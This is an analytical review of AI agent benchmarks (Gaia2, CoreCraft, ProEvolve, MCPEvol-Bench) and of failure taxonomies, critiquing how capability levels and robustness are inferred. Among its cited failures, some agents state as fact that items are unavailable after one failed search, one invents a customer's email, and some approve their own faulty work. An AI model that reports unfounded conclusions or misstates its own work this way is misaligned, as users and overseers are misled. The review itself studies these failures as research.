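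The scaffold's limit of one tool call per step was another possible cause of the low time scores, so the researchers tested a version that can make several calls at once. With this version, GPT-5 at low effort finished time scenarios 207 seconds sooner on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. Both changes could be due to chance, and both scores remain far below those in the instant setting. Parallel calls evidently don't help much if the model still spends too long reasoning before making them.

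In their 2026 conference talk, Froger and colleagues argued that future agents should respond quickly when a task is urgent and think longer when there is time. None of the agents in the main table did this. A deployed agent would also have to handle delays that Gaia2 deliberately excludes. *ARE* reports that commercial models scored lower in real-time tests, largely because their providers limited how often the agent could call them. The researchers left those results out because nobody could reproduce them.

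### Strong and weak agents in a team

When app-agents replaced the apps, GPT-5 scored lower at high effort (17.9%) than at low effort (24.6%). Froger and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Slowness is a plausible cause, since the app-agents ran on the same model and also had to reason.

The researchers tested all four pairings of a weak model, Llama 4 Maverick, and a strong one, Claude 4 Sonnet, to separate the effects of the two roles. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which mixed team got which score.

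| Main agent | App-agents | Score in the paper's table | Score in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama | Claude | 18.3 | 16.2 |
| Claude | Llama | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| Claude | Claude | 29.3 | 29.3 |

The same contradiction appears in *ARE* and the later Gaia2 paper, and it remains unresolved. Anyone who can afford only one strong model would do better to use it for the app-agents if the table is right, but as the main agent if the text is right. However, the difference is only 2.1 points, and each score is an average of three runs.

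The main finding holds whichever version is correct. Upgrading either role alone roughly doubled the all-Llama team's score. The separate gains of 7.7 and 9.8 points add up to 17.5, compared with 20.8 from upgrading both roles. The standard error on the all-Claude score is 2.9 points, so the gains could be additive. Clear instructions and accurate execution both matter, so the category score measures more than the main agent's ability to coordinate.

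The researchers also varied the share of apps that they replaced with agents. As the share increased, Llama made fewer errors per tool call and benefited more from repeated attempts at the same task, but Sonnet's score for a given number of tokens didn't improve. One explanation they offer is that splitting up a task gives each agent a smaller problem but also lets agents misunderstand each other. A weak model may gain more from the smaller problems than it loses through misunderstandings, while a strong one can already handle the whole task.

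### Cost, speed and the number of tool calls

Sonnet scored 34.8% overall, and GPT-5 at low effort scored 34.6%. Sonnet was much faster but cost roughly three times as much at September 2025 prices, slightly more than GPT-5 at high effort. In their leaderboard update, the Gaia2 team explain that Sonnet writes less per step but takes more steps, and that most of the expense comes from text the model reads rather than writes.

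Steps are expensive because the model rereads the whole trajectory each time. If every step adds $a$ tokens, then over $n$ steps the model reads

$$a(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, not counting its fixed instructions. Twice as many steps therefore mean almost four times as much rereading. This is also why thinking can pay for itself. With thinking switched on, both Sonnet and Qwen3-235B wrote more per step but needed fewer steps, and they achieved higher scores at a lower cost per solved scenario.

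The best model on Gaia2 depended on the spending limit per scenario. When the limit was very low, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved the most scenarios, even though its overall score was only 13.7%. With higher limits, every model eventually reached a point where spending more produced hardly any additional successes. People were slower than all the models, partly because they had to use the researchers' test interface, but an average annotator could solve every task.

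Overall scores rose with the average number of tool calls a model made. Froger and colleagues said in their talk that weaker models tend to give up after a few failed calls, while strong ones read much more before their first write. Reading first makes sense on a phone with hundreds of thousands of tokens of content, where an agent that writes too early may message the wrong person. The models used the apps in nearly the same proportions, so a preference for particular apps can't explain the differences in scores.

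But the correlation doesn't show that searching longer would help an agent. More capable models may be better at deciding what to look for, and the thinking versions of Sonnet and Qwen3 did better with fewer steps. The test also contributes to the pattern, because a failed turn ends the run and gives unsuccessful agents fewer chances to make calls. A fairer comparison would count only the calls made in the first turn, or make the same model search longer and see whether its score improved.

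### Results for newer models

The September 2025 table is not a reliable guide to today's best models. A copy of Meta's leaderboard stored in June 2026 had no entry later than 30 September 2025, and Meta had submitted every result on it. The most recent entry was DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus, which had the highest overall score of any open model at 23.1%, ahead of the original DeepSeek-V3.1 at 21.9% and Kimi-K2 at 20.1%.

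The best evidence on newer models comes from *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026), Meta's translated version of the benchmark, published in August 2026. The paper also reports scores on the English scenarios in four of the seven categories. Its scores are pass@3, so a model passes a scenario if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| English pass@3 | Search | Execution | Adaptability | Ambiguity |
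|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 58.8 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 44.4 |

These figures aren't comparable with the 2025 table, because pass@3 is more generous than pass@1 and the scaffold and the verifier's language model were different. But pass@3 can't be lower than pass@1 for the same runs, so GPT-5.4's single-attempt score on ambiguity was at most 41.4%, below the older GPT-5's 51.9%. The newer model wasn't necessarily worse at ambiguity, because Caciolai and colleagues used the default reasoning effort rather than the highest, and GPT-5's results show how much that setting can matter.

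All seven models in the study did best on search, followed by execution, adaptability and ambiguity. They scored between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower on average in the ten other languages than in English. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 9.1 points on pass@3, but 17.5 points on the share of scenarios it solved in all three attempts, so its main problem outside English was inconsistency. The researchers estimated that 55% of the model's losses were genuine agent failures, 35% came from translation defects and 10% from the verifier.

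Translation can change what a scenario tests. In one ambiguity task, the user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US", although he has two. In English, Claude noticed the mismatch and asked which one he meant. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, the request could refer to one contact or several, and Claude deleted both.

Caciolai and colleagues didn't test time, noise or collaboration. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did include time scenarios, but it used cheaper models and apparently only 32 scenarios per category, so a single scenario changes a score by about three points. On these, plain agents scored 21.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 25.0% with Gemini 3 Flash and 28.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because the set-up was different, it's impossible to say how much of the rise since 2025 is due to better models.

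Feng and colleagues' comparison of scaffolds is more informative. They ran Gemini 3 Flash in several systems where a lead agent delegates work to sub-agents. On time scenarios, the plain agent scored 25.0%, two existing delegation systems scored 0% and 3.1%, and the researchers' own system scored 37.5%. Their system lets a sub-agent pause mid-task to ask the lead agent for a new goal or more tools, whereas the older systems mostly make such changes only after a sub-agent has finished or hit an error. With so few scenarios, the improvement from 25.0% to 37.5% is only four extra successes and could be partly luck. The gap between 0% and 37.5% is much harder to attribute to luck, and it comes entirely from the program around the model.

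## Capability levels inferred from failed runs

Ritchie and colleagues gave agents 150 ordinary office tasks, had people read the failed runs, and derived five levels of capability from the mistakes. Gaia2, by contrast, defines its capability labels in advance.

The researchers all work for Surge AI, which sells training data and simulated environments to AI developers. The company benefits if developers believe their models have gaps that such products can close. This doesn't justify dismissing the findings, but it gives readers more reason to want the counts behind them, which the paper doesn't include.

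### A simulated computer shop

The sandbox is CoreCraft, a fictional online retailer of computer parts, and the agent works in customer support. It has tools to search and update records of customers, orders, products and support tickets. People with customer support experience wrote the tasks. An easy task is to count the refunds in July 2025. A harder one is to explain why a processor, a motherboard and some memory are incompatible, and to find the cheapest fix.

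The agent receives its instructions, a description of each tool and a single message with the task. It can then make any number of tool calls before giving a final answer. The paper describes no environment events, so the shop apparently changes only when the agent acts. The new information that tests adaptability therefore comes from unexpected results of the agent's own tool calls, whereas in Gaia2 it comes from scheduled events.

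People wrote a detailed rubric for each task, listing what a correct answer must contain, and a language model used it to judge whether each run succeeded. Human evaluators then read the failed trajectories and sorted them by type of failure. The paper doesn't report how often two evaluators chose the same type for the same run.

### The five levels

The lowest level is tool use, which means calling tools with suitable arguments and correctly using what they return. In one task, agents had to find customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tier who had outstanding high-priority tickets. GPT-4o found the customers, but then searched for tickets whose *status* was "high", although the tool had a separate *priority* argument. Amazon's Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer ID.

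The next level up is planning, which means breaking a task into subtasks and carrying them out in a sensible order. In one task, the agent had to list everyone who had ordered a certain motherboard in August 2025, following a product recall. It needed to look up the product's ID, search for orders containing that ID and return the customers' names. Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium skipped the lookup and put the product's name in the ID field. GPT-4o found the ID, but according to an earlier Surge AI blog post on the study, it then searched only for fulfilled orders and left out the paid and pending ones.

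Adaptability means noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. In one task, a customer asked whether either of two graphics cards from Vortex Labs would work with the parts from her last order. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max planned the task correctly and searched for the brand "Vortex Labs". The database spelled it "VortexLabs", so the search returned nothing, and all three models told her that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got an empty result, but treated it as suspect and searched by product name instead.

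The fourth level, groundedness, means keeping to the facts that the agent has been given or found. Kimi K2 Turbo's instructions stated that the date was 15 September 2025. When asked for orders from 25 to 31 August, the model searched 2024 but gave the year as 2025 in its answer. A customer-support manager could not tell from that answer that anything was wrong.

Common-sense reasoning is the top level and covers inferences beyond the explicit instructions. In one task, GPT-5 had to find tickets filed under "other" that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund because her son had used her card without permission, and said the package had arrived a few hours earlier. Since she already had the goods, this was a return, not a cancellation. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but left it off the list. In another task, a customer asked for a graphics card under $900 and wrote, "My name under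 my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 took this as a request to change the account name, but she was only telling it which account to look up.

The boundaries between these levels are less clear than the examples suggest. Nova 1 Pro put a loyalty tier in a customer-ID field and a product name in a product-ID field. Both errors put the wrong value in an ID field, but the evaluators classified one as a tool-use failure and the other as a planning failure. They based this distinction on what they thought had caused each mistake, though Surge AI concedes that nobody can know exactly what the models were "thinking".

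The top level has a similar problem. When asked to identify customers who were probably gamers, GPT-5 searched August's orders one day at a time and looked up individual products. Finding the gaming products first and then searching for orders that contained them would have been much quicker. Ritchie and colleagues call this a failure of common sense, but it fits their definition of planning at least as well. Classifying it as planning would put one of GPT-5's failures near the bottom of the hierarchy.

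### Scores on CoreCraft since 2025

In the December 2025 results, GPT-5.2 completed 61% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 57%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40%, up from 19% for its predecessor, and Nova 2 Pro scored 27%, up from 4%. If each model attempted each task once, a score near 60% has a standard error of about four points. The gains for Gemini and Nova are far too large to be chance, but GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 amounts to about six tasks and may well be chance. The paper's text ranks Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro directly behind GPT-5.2, which contradicts GPT-5's 57% unless the ranking covers only the newest models.

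Surge AI has since published several more sets of scores. In February 2026, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues reported results in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* for 150 tasks held back from a training experiment and for a newer benchmark set with added tasks. Surge AI's *Leaderboards* page listed further results that spring. The newest scores, from late November 2026, are on the page that also carries Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmarks.

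| Results | Highest score | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, 61% | 61% (high effort) |
| February 2026, held-back tasks | GPT-5.1, 36.9% | 24.8% (effort not stated) |
| February 2026, benchmark set | Claude Opus 4.6, 30.8% | 29.7% (high effort) |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.2, 42.6% | 42.6% (extra-high effort) |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 80.5% | not among the models shown |

GPT-5.2 at high effort fell from 61% to 29.7% in about two months, so the test must have become harder. The tasks had changed, and Mehta and colleagues pass a run only if it meets every item in the rubric, a condition that the December paper doesn't state. The ranking of the models also varies, with GPT-5 scoring 30.5% on the held-back tasks, ahead of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 has the same score in February and in spring, which suggests that the tasks didn't change between those dates. If so, extra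 reasoning effort alone raised GPT-5.2's score by about 13 points, more than the gap between the three leading models in February.

The paper's headline finding, that the best models fail about 40% of tasks, is out of date. In November, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Neon both scored 77.4%, just behind Gemini 4 Carbon. The leaderboard doesn't explain how the current tasks relate to the older ones, so it's unclear how much of the rise since spring comes from better models. Some of it may also come from training on similar tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks, and its score on held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, level with GPT-5.1. Its scores on four tests from outside CoreCraft rose less, by 2.0 to 7.4 points.

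The leaderboard has no breakdown by level, so it can't show whether the remaining fifth of failures are mostly failures of common sense, as the hierarchy would predict.

### Do the levels form a hierarchy?

Ritchie and colleagues report that weak models failed mostly at tool use and planning, while strong ones failed mostly at groundedness and common sense. In a blog post, Surge AI concludes from this pattern that a model can begin to show common sense only once it is highly proficient at the levels below, but also calls the hierarchy "only a first approximation". Ritchie and colleagues are even more cautious in the paper. They accept that the capabilities overlap, reinforce one another and develop in parallel, and they recommend using the levels to diagnose problems.

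The paper leaves the counts of failures by level to future work, so readers can't check the pattern it describes. Even if the counts matched the description, they wouldn't show that the levels depend on each other. The pattern could arise simply because an agent that fails early never reaches the later difficulties, as in Gaia2's adaptability scenarios.

Suppose every task requires correct tool use and planning, followed by one common-sense inference, and that two agents make the inference correctly 70% of the time when they get that far. The weak agent gets that far in 20% of its runs and the strong one in 95%. The share of each agent's failures that readers would attribute to common sense is then

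$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{1 - 0.20 \times 0.70} \approx 7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{1 - 0.95 \times 0.70} \approx 85\%.$$

The two agents have exactly the same common sense, but someone reading the failed runs would conclude that common sense is the strong agent's main weakness and that the weak agent is still struggling with the basics. Ritchie and colleagues describe this mechanism when they write that weak models rarely reached the point where common sense was the bottleneck. They treat it as part of the hierarchy, but it is a reason why failed runs can't establish one.

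A mistake early in a run can mask later ones, so the masking doesn't always go from lower levels to higher ones. Kimi used the wrong year, which spoiled its search for orders, and GPT-5 misread Sarah Kim's request, the starting point for the rest of the task. After a mistake like these, a later planning failure might go unnoticed.

Newer runs in the same shop also fit the hierarchy poorly. In a later post about CoreCraft, Surge AI describes how Claude Opus 4.6 searched the shop's help articles for a cooling problem. According to its description, the search tool matched exact text, so short search terms worked best. Opus tried six phrases, such as "cooling fan not starting", and got no results. Either "cooling" or "fan" would have found the right article. GPT-5.2 made nine failed searches about a monitor without trying "monitor" or the product's name, which it already had. These are failures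 of adaptability, much like the Vortex Labs search, by two of the strongest models of early 2026.

Adaptability also varied a lot from task to task. When GPT-5.2 had to find the most popular motherboard, it discovered that each order search returned at most ten results, said the count was impossible and suggested asking a colleague. Opus 4.6, which failed to shorten a search phrase on another task, got around this limit by repeating the searches with earlier date ranges until it had every order. It's hard to place such an agent above or below a level called adaptability.

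These failures are hand-picked, so they don't show how often strong models make such mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues also allow for them, writing that proficiency at a level doesn't imply perfection. But if strong models can fail at any level and the levels develop in parallel, the hierarchy rules out very little until someone measures the failure rates.

### Evidence that would show an ordering

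Inferring capability levels from failed runs would require at least a count of each model's failures by level, with two or more people labelling every run without seeing each other's labels. For common sense, an evaluator should also divide the failures by the number of runs that reached a point requiring common sense, rather than by all runs.

A more direct method is to help weak agents past the earlier obstacles. An evaluator could give GPT-4o the full list of tickets and ask only which ones are returns. If it recognised the refund request as often as GPT-5 did, its common sense would be no worse, and its earlier failures would have hidden this. If it did much worse, the two models would differ in common sense as well as in tool use.

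With separate scores for each level, evaluators could also check which combinations of levels models master. If a model either has or hasn't mastered each of five levels, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible profiles. A strict hierarchy permits only six of them, because mastering a level requires mastering every level below it. A model that stays grounded but can't adapt would be evidence against the hierarchy. Evaluators would need to set the threshold for mastery in advance and include both easy and hard tasks at every level. If the tool-use tasks were all easy and the common-sense tasks all hard, the results would fit the hierarchy even if the abilities were unrelated.

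Even a perfect set of profiles wouldn't prove that one ability requires another. To show that, researchers would have to improve one ability and measure the effect on the others. Mehta and colleagues' training experiment comes close, but they trained GLM 4.6 on all kinds of tasks at once. They report improvements in workflows, constraint handling and answer structure, so there's no way to tell whether one improvement led to the others.

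All of this would also have to hold outside customer support. Ritchie and colleagues tested one job in one fictional company, although the simulated company could support tasks in recruiting and marketing too. There is decent evidence that the individual failures are common elsewhere. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and found the same kinds of failure in otherwise unrelated evaluations. Data on the necessary scale also exists. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analysed around 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks to identify which abilities agents lack when they fail. However, recurring failures don't imply an order among the capabilities.

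### Other ways to sort the same failures

Researchers who read different runs have arrived at quite different categories. The best-known scheme, MAST, comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) and was developed for systems in which several agents work together. Human experts studied 150 trajectories and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The full dataset contains 1,642 labelled trajectories from seven systems, and a language model did most of the labelling.

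Cemri and colleagues report good agreement between their human coders, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters most for rare failures. If two coders each see a certain failure in 10% of runs, they will agree on 82% of runs by chance alone, so an impressive-looking 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.72.

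A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it comes from just 15 trajectories. Some of the 14 types will hardly have appeared in so few runs, so the figure reflects agreement on the common types more than on the rare ones.

The Sarah Kim request would be classified differently under MAST than under Surge's taxonomy. MAST includes failure to ask for clarification, which fits an agent that goes ahead despite an ambiguous instruction. That label implies that GPT-5 should have asked what the customer meant, whereas Surge's implies that it should have worked this out itself, since a quick search would have turned up an existing customer with that name. A developer who relied on MAST would therefore train the agent to ask more questions, while one who relied on Surge would train it to investigate more before asking.

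Some of MAST's failure types also depend on the systems it came from. For example, a lone agent in the CoreCraft shop can't ignore another agent's input. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that certain types don't apply to some teams of agents either. When each agent keeps its context private, the team has no shared conversation to lose or restart.

AgentErrorTaxonomy, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 as part of *AgentDebug*, sorts errors by the part of the agent that produced them: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. The failed runs come from three benchmarks covering household tasks in a text game, online shopping and general research questions. Surge's adaptability failures would mostly fall under reflection, because the agent misjudged the result of its own action.

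Kimi's wrong year is harder to place in this scheme. It would be a memory error if the model had lost track of the date in its instructions, but its final answer gave the correct year. This suggests that the model still had the date and wrote the wrong argument, which would be an action error, much closer to Surge's lowest level than to groundedness, its second highest.

JV Roig, also in 2025, derived four failure archetypes from 900 runs by three models on tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. Roig is the sole author, so there was probably no second coder to check the labels. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises two of the archetypes: "context pollution", where distracting material corrupts the agent's reasoning, and "fragile execution", where performance breaks down under load or in unusual cases. In the third, the agent acts before checking the facts, and in the fourth, it is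 over-helpful and substitutes something else for a missing item.

In the recall task, Nova 1 Pro acted too early, guessing a product ID when it could have looked one up. Surge classifies this as a planning failure, near the bottom of its hierarchy, but in Roig's terms it is a failure to ground an action in facts. If it is a grounding failure, then weak models also fail at groundedness, Surge's fourth level, and the supposed progression from planning to groundedness may result from how the failures were labeled.

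Roig's warning about substitution also complicates the Vortex Labs example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right to look for a close match to Penny's request, because the cards existed under a slightly different spelling. If the shop had never stocked them, quietly offering a similar card would have been wrong, and the three models that reported no match would have been right. An agent needs to be able to tell these two situations apart.

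### Choosing one cause

Disagreements like these would remain even if everyone used the same categories, because most failures have more than one cause. In the Vortex Labs runs, the agent searched for a spelling that the database didn't recognise, didn't try another search, and told the customer as a fact that the shop didn't carry the cards. Either the correct spelling or a second search would have saved the run. Which of these errors counts as *the* cause depends on the labeller's rule.

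*Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, labels each one by the first subtask that went wrong. In the Vortex Labs runs, that is the search for the graphics cards. *AgentRx* assigns each of its 115 failed runs one critical step and one category. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* explains that the critical step is the first one from which the agent can't recover. The agent could have searched again at any time before it replied to Penny, so under this rule the critical step would be the decision to stop and answer. Labellers reading the same run would therefore attribute the failure to the search query under the first rule and to the agent's judgement under the second.

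The rules also differ on mistakes that the agent corrects. Ritchie and colleagues recorded a lapse in groundedness when Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a customer's email address, even though it noticed that the search had failed and found the customer another way. *Aegis* ignores corrected errors that don't affect the outcome. A developer who wants to know how often an agent invents facts would do better to count corrected errors, while someone who only wants to raise the success rate can leave them out.

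Labellers can give a run several labels instead of choosing one. In *UniACE* (2026), a language model assigns each failed run to one of six categories, or to more than one if several problems contributed. This keeps more information, but the published percentages are shares of all labels, so a run with three labels counts three times.

Some runs fail because the test is flawed. A shop search that can't match "Vortex Labs" to "VortexLabs" is arguably bad software, though the task was solvable, since Claude succeeded. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates failures of the agent from defects in the task, such as ambiguous instructions or broken environments. Its human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.929 on a set of software tasks. Annotators can probably agree more easily on whether the agent or the task was at fault than on which of five abilities the agent lacked.

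Many projects now use language models to label failed runs because trajectories are long and human annotators are expensive. *MAESTRO* (2026) had three additional models judge the same outputs from teams of agents, using the same definitions of failure. The judges disagreed about the detailed causes, so the choice of judge can change the apparent mix of failures.

A label also means little if the same flaw is common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's types to both failed and successful runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, an agent wrongly approved its own faulty work in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. The flaw is clearly associated with failure in both models, but GPT-OSS often succeeded despite it. Surge's evaluators categorised only failed runs, so their results can't show how often successful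 agents in the shop also skipped a lookup or used the wrong year.

The best way to confirm a suspected cause is to change it and run the agent again. *ProbeAgent* (2026) moves in this direction by turning explanations of observed failures into new tests that an agent can run. For the Vortex Labs failure, an evaluator could create two versions of the shop that differ only in whether the brand's spelling matches Penny's. If Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only the version with matching spelling, the mismatch would almost certainly be a cause of the failure. A third version could return the message "no exact match, try a broader search". If the agent also passed that version, it was able to adapt and had only failed to notice that it needed to.

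## Experiments that change the tools between versions of an environment

Li and colleagues at Amazon and UC Berkeley also make one change and rerun the agent, but they change whole sets of tools. Their method, ProEvolve, creates successive versions of an online shop by editing a graph of data fields and tools. They argue that the change in an agent's score between versions measures a specific capability. The edits are well defined, but the scores don't support that claim.

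### A shop that gains and loses tools

Suppose the shop doesn't offer payment in instalments. Its graph contains a customer's ID, her orders and the total for each order. An edit that adds instalments creates nodes for a payment plan, such as its ID, the amount due and the next due date, and links them to the order. The new links add tools, perhaps one that sets up a plan and one that looks it up.

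A second edit adds shortcuts, which replace a chain of tool calls with a single tool. Without a shortcut, an agent telling a customer when her next payment is due has to find her orders, then the plan for each order, then the due dates. A program finds chains like this by taking random walks through the graph, and a language model picks the ones worth replacing.

A third edit removes something, such as the tool that sets up plans. In one published example, the shopping cart is down for maintenance, so the agent can help customers browse but can't add items to a cart. In another, an airline withdraws its search for direct flights, so the agent has to use the general search and discard flights with stops.

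Li and colleagues made fifty such sequences, all starting from the same shop and introducing additions, then shortcuts, then removals. Their total of 200 versions counts the starting shop fifty times, so 150 are new. Each version has 15 tasks, for a total of 3,000, and each task consists of roughly five to ten requests from a customer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code and the tasks, played the customer and judged whether the agent had met each request. It was also one of the five agents tested, though it did not rank first.

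The table shows success, scored separately for each request. The last two columns compare the final version with the first and next-to-last versions.

| Model | Start | After additions | After shortcuts | After removals | Final minus start | Final minus previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
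| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

GPT-5 also made more tool calls at every stage, averaging 8.1 per task at the start, 12.8 after additions, 14.9 after shortcuts and 20.6 after removals, the version where it performed worst.

### What a difference between versions measures

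Li and colleagues compare every version with the start. They read the change after additions as a measure of how well an agent copes with a richer shop, the change after shortcuts as a measure of efficiency, and the change after removals as a measure of robustness. But the edits accumulate, so the final version contains all three. For GPT-5, the steps add up like this:

$$\underbrace{+0.08}_{\text{additions}}\;\underbrace{+\,0.13}_{\text{shortcuts}}\;\underbrace{-\,0.32}_{\text{removals}} = -0.11.$$

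The published figure of −0.11 hides most of the fall, because GPT-5 had gained 0.21 before the removals.

The choice of baseline also changes which models look robust. Compared with the starting scores, Qwen3's score fell most after the removals and Gemini's didn't fall at all. If each version is compared with the previous one instead, GPT-5's score fell most and Gemini's fell by 0.09. The shortcuts also look less helpful when compared with the previous version. Li and colleagues report that most models benefited from them, and three of the five did beat their starting score, but only GPT-5 and Opus beat the score they had just before the shortcuts appeared.

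Even the better baseline doesn't isolate the effect of a removal, because each version has tasks sampled from its own graph. A shop without a cart gets no tasks that need one, and a shop with a tool that summarises refunds may get tasks that the tool makes easy. Every version has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, which helps a bit, but those labels mostly reflect how many requests a task contains and how many of them change the shop's data. A cleaner comparison would reuse tasks that are possible in both versions, such as exchanging a swimsuit that arrived in the wrong colour.

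A more basic problem with calling any of this adaptation is that the agents in the table had no experience of earlier versions. An agent that first encounters the shop after the cart has been removed has nothing to unlearn, so its score measures only how well it handles a shop without a cart.

### Why agents failed in the altered shops

In the main text of their paper, Li and colleagues name wrong or obsolete tool use as the most common kind of failure. But their appendix shows that when Claude Opus 4.5 had no records of earlier versions, 55–65% of its failures were cases where it knew about the right tool and didn't call it, often because it was waiting for the customer to take the next step. The share was about the same in all four versions, including the starting one, where nothing is obsolete, so most of these failures had little to do with the changes.

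Another 20–25% of the failures were requests that no available tool could fulfil, such as starting a live chat. Opus failed about half of all requests in the starting shop, so if the sampled failures are typical, at least a tenth of all requests there were impossible.

After tools were removed, agents more often failed because they received an error and didn't find another way to complete the task. Repeating a call makes sense when a tool fails temporarily, but not when it has been removed. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-5's 20.6 calls to such repetition. That's plausible, but their detailed breakdown covers Opus, which made fewer calls after the removals.

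### How real tool servers change

A language model generates ProEvolve's edits, which are changes a shop might plausibly make. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from records of real changes to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for offering a program's tools to an agent.

Researchers tested 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They also collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers that developers had published as packages. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and dropped another 22.1%.

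*SchemaCaps* (2026) compared successive releases of 45 server packages and found 553 changes to the input format of an existing tool. At least 323 of them made some previously valid calls invalid, so an agent used to the old format could make calls that no longer work. Agents aren't necessarily warned about such changes. After a census of 21,643 servers, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) recommended that registries track versions of each server's tools, so that an agent's software can detect what has changed.

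Liu and colleagues wanted to test agents on the old versions, but many no longer ran. They therefore sorted the observed changes into patterns and turned these into eleven types of edit, such as adding a tool, adding an optional argument or rewriting a description. Claude Opus 4.5 applied the edits to the source code of 123 servers, one edit per round, and a second model tested the results. Agents then attempted the same 201 tasks with the original servers and with the servers as they stood after three and five rounds. A language model scored how well the agents fulfilled each task from 1 to 10.

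| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 |

GPT-5.4's fall of 13.7% is therefore a loss of one point on the judge's scale, and doesn't mean it completed 13.7% fewer tasks. Opus lost much less, although it started level with the other two leading models. The weakest models' scores barely changed, probably because they had done so little of the work to begin with.

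A harmless-looking edit to a tool can make an agent fail. In one case, the user wanted a train from Hangzhou to Beijing. The original ticket search listed the trains, and GPT-5.4 earned full marks. The edited search also accepted optional minimum and maximum prices, which GPT-5.4 could have left out to search exactly as before. Instead, it set both to zero, found no trains and kept making faulty calls, so it scored 4.

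The new search was easier to misuse. Outdated knowledge doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5.4, like the agents in the altered shops, had never used the original tool. The benchmark's design may also exaggerate the effect of the edits, because it favored the original tools. Liu and colleagues generated the tasks from the original servers and kept only those that a language model rated as solvable and that passed a check of trial runs.

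A test on real old versions of the servers fits this explanation. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current servers and 6.63 with older ones, and both Claude models also did worse with the older ones. The real updates had therefore made the tasks easier, although Liu and colleagues take the result as confirmation that real changes cause the same problems as their simulated ones. Agents did worse whenever the tools differed from those the tasks were written for, whether the tools were older or newer.

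### Additions, removals and the common ground

The two studies seem to contradict each other about which changes do harm. In the altered shops, most scores held steady or rose after additions, and all five fell after removals. On the edited servers, adding a tool lowered scores more than any other change, by 0.96 points, while removing one lowered them by only 0.13.

Differences in the edits and the tasks explain most of the contradiction. When Liu and colleagues remove a tool, another tool takes over its function, so the agent can still do everything it could before. Li and colleagues remove the function itself. When tools are added, a shop that gains instalment payments can also gain tasks that use them, whereas the 201 server tasks never needed the added tools, which could only distract the agent. The effects of single edits on the servers are also rough estimates, because Liu and colleagues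 divided each change in score equally among all the edits that might have contributed.

In both studies, agents usually formed calls correctly. Wrong arguments accounted for less than 10% of Opus's failures in the shops. On the servers, the edits didn't noticeably increase invalid calls or wrong choices of tool, but planning errors and errors in interpreting results each rose by about a third. In both studies, a score with one version of the tools was also a poor predictor of the score with the next. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were practically tied on the original servers and half a point apart after five edits.

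### When experience misleads

To test whether an agent can cope with a change, an evaluator has to let it experience the old tools first. Li and colleagues tried this by giving agents either transcripts or summaries of runs in earlier versions of the same shop. They report that these records often reduced success, which they attribute to agents relying on outdated information.

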